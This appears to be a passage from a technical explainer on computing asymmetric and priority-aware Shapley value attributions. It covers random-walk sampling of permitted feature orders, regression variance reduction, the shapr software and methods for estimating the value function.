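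It can be hard to draw each permitted order with the right probability. If we draw from all orders and discard the forbidden ones, we may discard nearly every draw. For example, only about one order in 50,000 respects the detailed census graph of 26 arrows that Lee and colleagues used. When the features are grouped into blocks that must stay in order, we can shuffle the features within each block. Similarly, for the cancer data, van de Wiel and colleagues shuffle all the features, then rearrange the genes and tumour stage among the places they occupy so that tumour stage comes after all the genes.

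For other graphs, we can build an order from first feature to last, choosing each feature with probability proportional to the number of permitted orders that begin with the features chosen so far, followed by that one. This gives all permitted orders exactly equal weight, but it requires counting the orders at each step. *Beyond Shapley* provides a counting algorithm for graphs that have no loops even if we ignore the direction of the arrows. Drawing 30,000 orders for *Child* with this algorithm took 11 seconds.

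A random walk avoids counting altogether. We start from any permitted order and repeatedly pick two neighbouring features at random. If neither has to precede the other, we swap them with probability 1/2. Every swap is as likely as its reverse, so in the long run the walk visits all permitted orders equally often. With $X_1$ before $X_2$, it moves back and forth along the line

$$1,2,3\;\leftrightarrow\;1,3,2\;\leftrightarrow\;3,1,2.$$

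The walk must run until its current ordering barely depends on the starting one, which takes on the order of $n^3\log n$ steps according to *Generating uniform linear extensions using few random bits* (2025). A faster walk picks two positions at random and moves from one to the other, swapping each adjacent pair along the way if the precedence relation allows it. In *Optimal mixing of random-to-random shuffling on linear extensions*, Wang (2026) proved that this walk needs only on the order of $n\log n$ rounds for every precedence relation. Each round takes at most about $n$ swaps, so the total is on the order of $n^2\log n$. For 100 features, that is about a hundred times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors.

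### Sampling with priorities

The Priority-Aware Shapley Value gives permitted orders unequal weights, so its random walk has to favour some orders over others. Lee and colleagues again pick two neighbours and consider swapping them if the graph allows it. They accept the swap with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\text{average priority of the features available in }S_k}{\text{average priority of the features available in }S_k'}\right\}.$$

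Here $S_k$ contains the first $k$ features before the swap and $S_k'$ contains the first $k$ features after it, where $k$ is the position of the earlier neighbour. A feature is available in a set if it doesn't have to precede any other member. The fraction is the weight of the new order divided by the weight of the old one. Most of the long product that defines these weights cancels, so the walk can run without computing the total weight of all orders.

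Suppose $X_1$ must precede $X_2$ and the priorities are (1, 2, 1). Swapping the last two features of the order 1, 2, 3 changes the first two from $\{1,2\}$ to $\{1,3\}$. Only $X_2$ is available in $\{1,2\}$, so the average priority is 2. Both features are available in $\{1,3\}$, so the average is 1. The ratio is 2, so the walk always accepts this swap but accepts the reverse half the time. The order 1, 3, 2 therefore comes up twice as often as 1, 2, 3, matching their weights of 0.4 and 0.2.

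In simulations with 5 to 25 players (features or data points), the number of steps needed grew roughly as $n^2$, and unequal priorities made little difference. However, Lee and colleagues used a loose criterion, considering the walk long enough once the probability that one player precedes another was within 0.25 of its correct value for every pair.

They also tested the accuracy of the attributions with up to 8,192 players and got small errors from a few hundred sampled orders. These tests were easier than they might seem from the number of players, because the players came in blocks of 16 and the correct attributions depended only on the order within each block. The walk took 100,000 steps before the first recorded order, far fewer than the square of the number of players ($8{,}192^2$, or about 67 million). With a less orderly graph, a walk this short could stay close to its starting point.

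A regression can reduce the number of orders needed. Lee and colleagues approximate $v$ by a simpler function with one term for each player and one for each pair whose order is free:

$$\hat v(S)=v(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S}a_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}b_{ij}.$$

In this simpler function, $b_{ij}$ is the dividend of the pair, so it goes to whichever of the two comes later. The attribution of player $i$ under $\hat v$ is $a_i$ plus each $b_{ij}$ times the probability that $j$ comes before $i$. We estimate the attributions for the remainder, $v-\hat v$, from sampled orders as before and add them to those for $\hat v$, which by linearity gives the attributions for $v$. If $\hat v$ fits well, the remainder is small and so is its sampling error.

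In the tests, this improved accuracy for up to 512 players. With more, the regression could use too much of the computing budget, and with 2,048 it sometimes needed tens of gigabytes of memory.

### What the software does

Besides handling ordered blocks, the *shapr* package for R can treat a group of features as one, run calculations in parallel and keep adding sets of features until the estimates are stable. Jullum and colleagues also provide a Python version, *shaprpy*, which calls the R package and so needs R installed. It supports asymmetric values but not parallel calculation, and they describe it as less mature than the R package.

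For ordinary Shapley values, *shapr* uses KernelSHAP, a popular regression method. It finds the attributions whose sums best match $v(S)-v(\emptyset)$ across many sets $S$, with weights that depend on the size of each set. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn that this doesn't work for asymmetric values, because the right weights differ between features.

In the three-feature example, suppose $X_1$ forms the first block and $X_2$ and $X_3$ the second. If we leave out the forbidden sets but keep the usual regression weights, we get $(0.183, 0.083, 0.483)$ instead of the correct $(0.200, 0.075, 0.475)$. The wrong values still add up to 0.75.

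Jullum and colleagues write that *shapr* restricts the calculation to permitted sets, but they don't describe separate weights for asymmetric values. Users can check whether the attributions in the first block $U$ add up to $v(U)-v(\emptyset)$. They can also avoid the problem by running an ordinary Shapley calculation for each block, with all earlier blocks known.

For the cancer study, van de Wiel and colleagues wrote additional code, GeneSHAP, that calculates the exact weights and allows some features to enter the order at any point. If there are too many sets of features to evaluate, GeneSHAP draws a permitted order, cuts it at a random place and evaluates $v$ on the features before the cut. After correcting for how often each set comes up, it uses each value of $v$ to help estimate the attributions of all features.

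### Estimating the value function

All these methods need $v(S)$, and on-manifold values are hard to estimate. Ideally, we would average the model's output over many people who share someone's known features. But ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so even a data set of several thousand people contains only a few matches for a typical combination and none for many rare ones. Every way of estimating $v(S)$ therefore relies on assumptions to make up for the missing data. These are the main options in *shapr*.

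| Method | How it estimates $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | Draws the missing features from a joint normal distribution |
| Copula | Keeps each feature's own distribution but models the dependence as normal |
| Empirical | Takes the missing features from real data points, with more weight on similar ones |
| Conditional trees | Sorts the data by the known features, with a new tree for each set, and draws from similar cases |
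| Neural network (*vaeac*) | Learns to fill in any combination of missing features |
| Regression | Predicts the model's output directly from the known features |

Jullum and colleagues call this the most computationally intensive part of the calculation. Combining methods can also be worthwhile, since a normal distribution may be good enough when only a few features are missing but not when most are.

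*shapr* can't easily model how 500 genes depend on the other features, so van de Wiel and colleagues used a further shortcut in the cancer study. They summarised the genes by ten numbers, which captured about half of the genes' variation. To fill in missing genes, they drew these ten numbers and then used the complete gene data of the patient whose numbers matched best. Using 20 numbers did not change the results qualitatively.

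Errors in $v(S)$ often limit the accuracy of the attributions because sampling more orders doesn't reduce them. *Beyond Shapley* gives a bound that adds the error in $v$ to the error from an imperfect order sampler. Checking efficiency doesn't reveal errors in $v(S)$ for intermediate sets, because those values cancel when we sum the attributions.

Asymmetric weights can increase the effect of an estimation error, because they concentrate on fewer sets. Suppose we estimate $v(\{1\})$ as 0.35 in the three-feature example, when the correct value is 0.45. The attribution of $X_1$ is then too low by 0.033 with equal weights on all six orders, by 0.067 with equal weights on the three orders that put $X_1$ before $X_2$, and by 0.10 with all the weight on an order that starts with $X_1$. But with fewer sets to estimate, we can use more computing time for each one.

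*shapr* compares estimation methods by the squared difference between each estimate of $v(S)$ and the model's full prediction, averaged over people and sets. The true conditional expectation has the lowest possible average, so a lower score means a better estimate. That lowest value is unknown for real data, so the score can rank methods but can't show how close any of them is to the true conditional expectation. The score also measures errors in $v$, which may partly cancel in the attributions. Still, Jullum and colleagues report that methods with lower scores tended to give more accurate Shapley values in a large simulation study.

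The experiments on sampling orders mostly avoided this difficulty. For *Child*, the researchers generated the data from a known network and could calculate $v(S)$ exactly for their decision trees, so the 8% error came only from the choice of orders. In the tests with 8,192 players, $v$ was a simple formula. With real data, the same number of sampled orders would usually give less accurate attributions.
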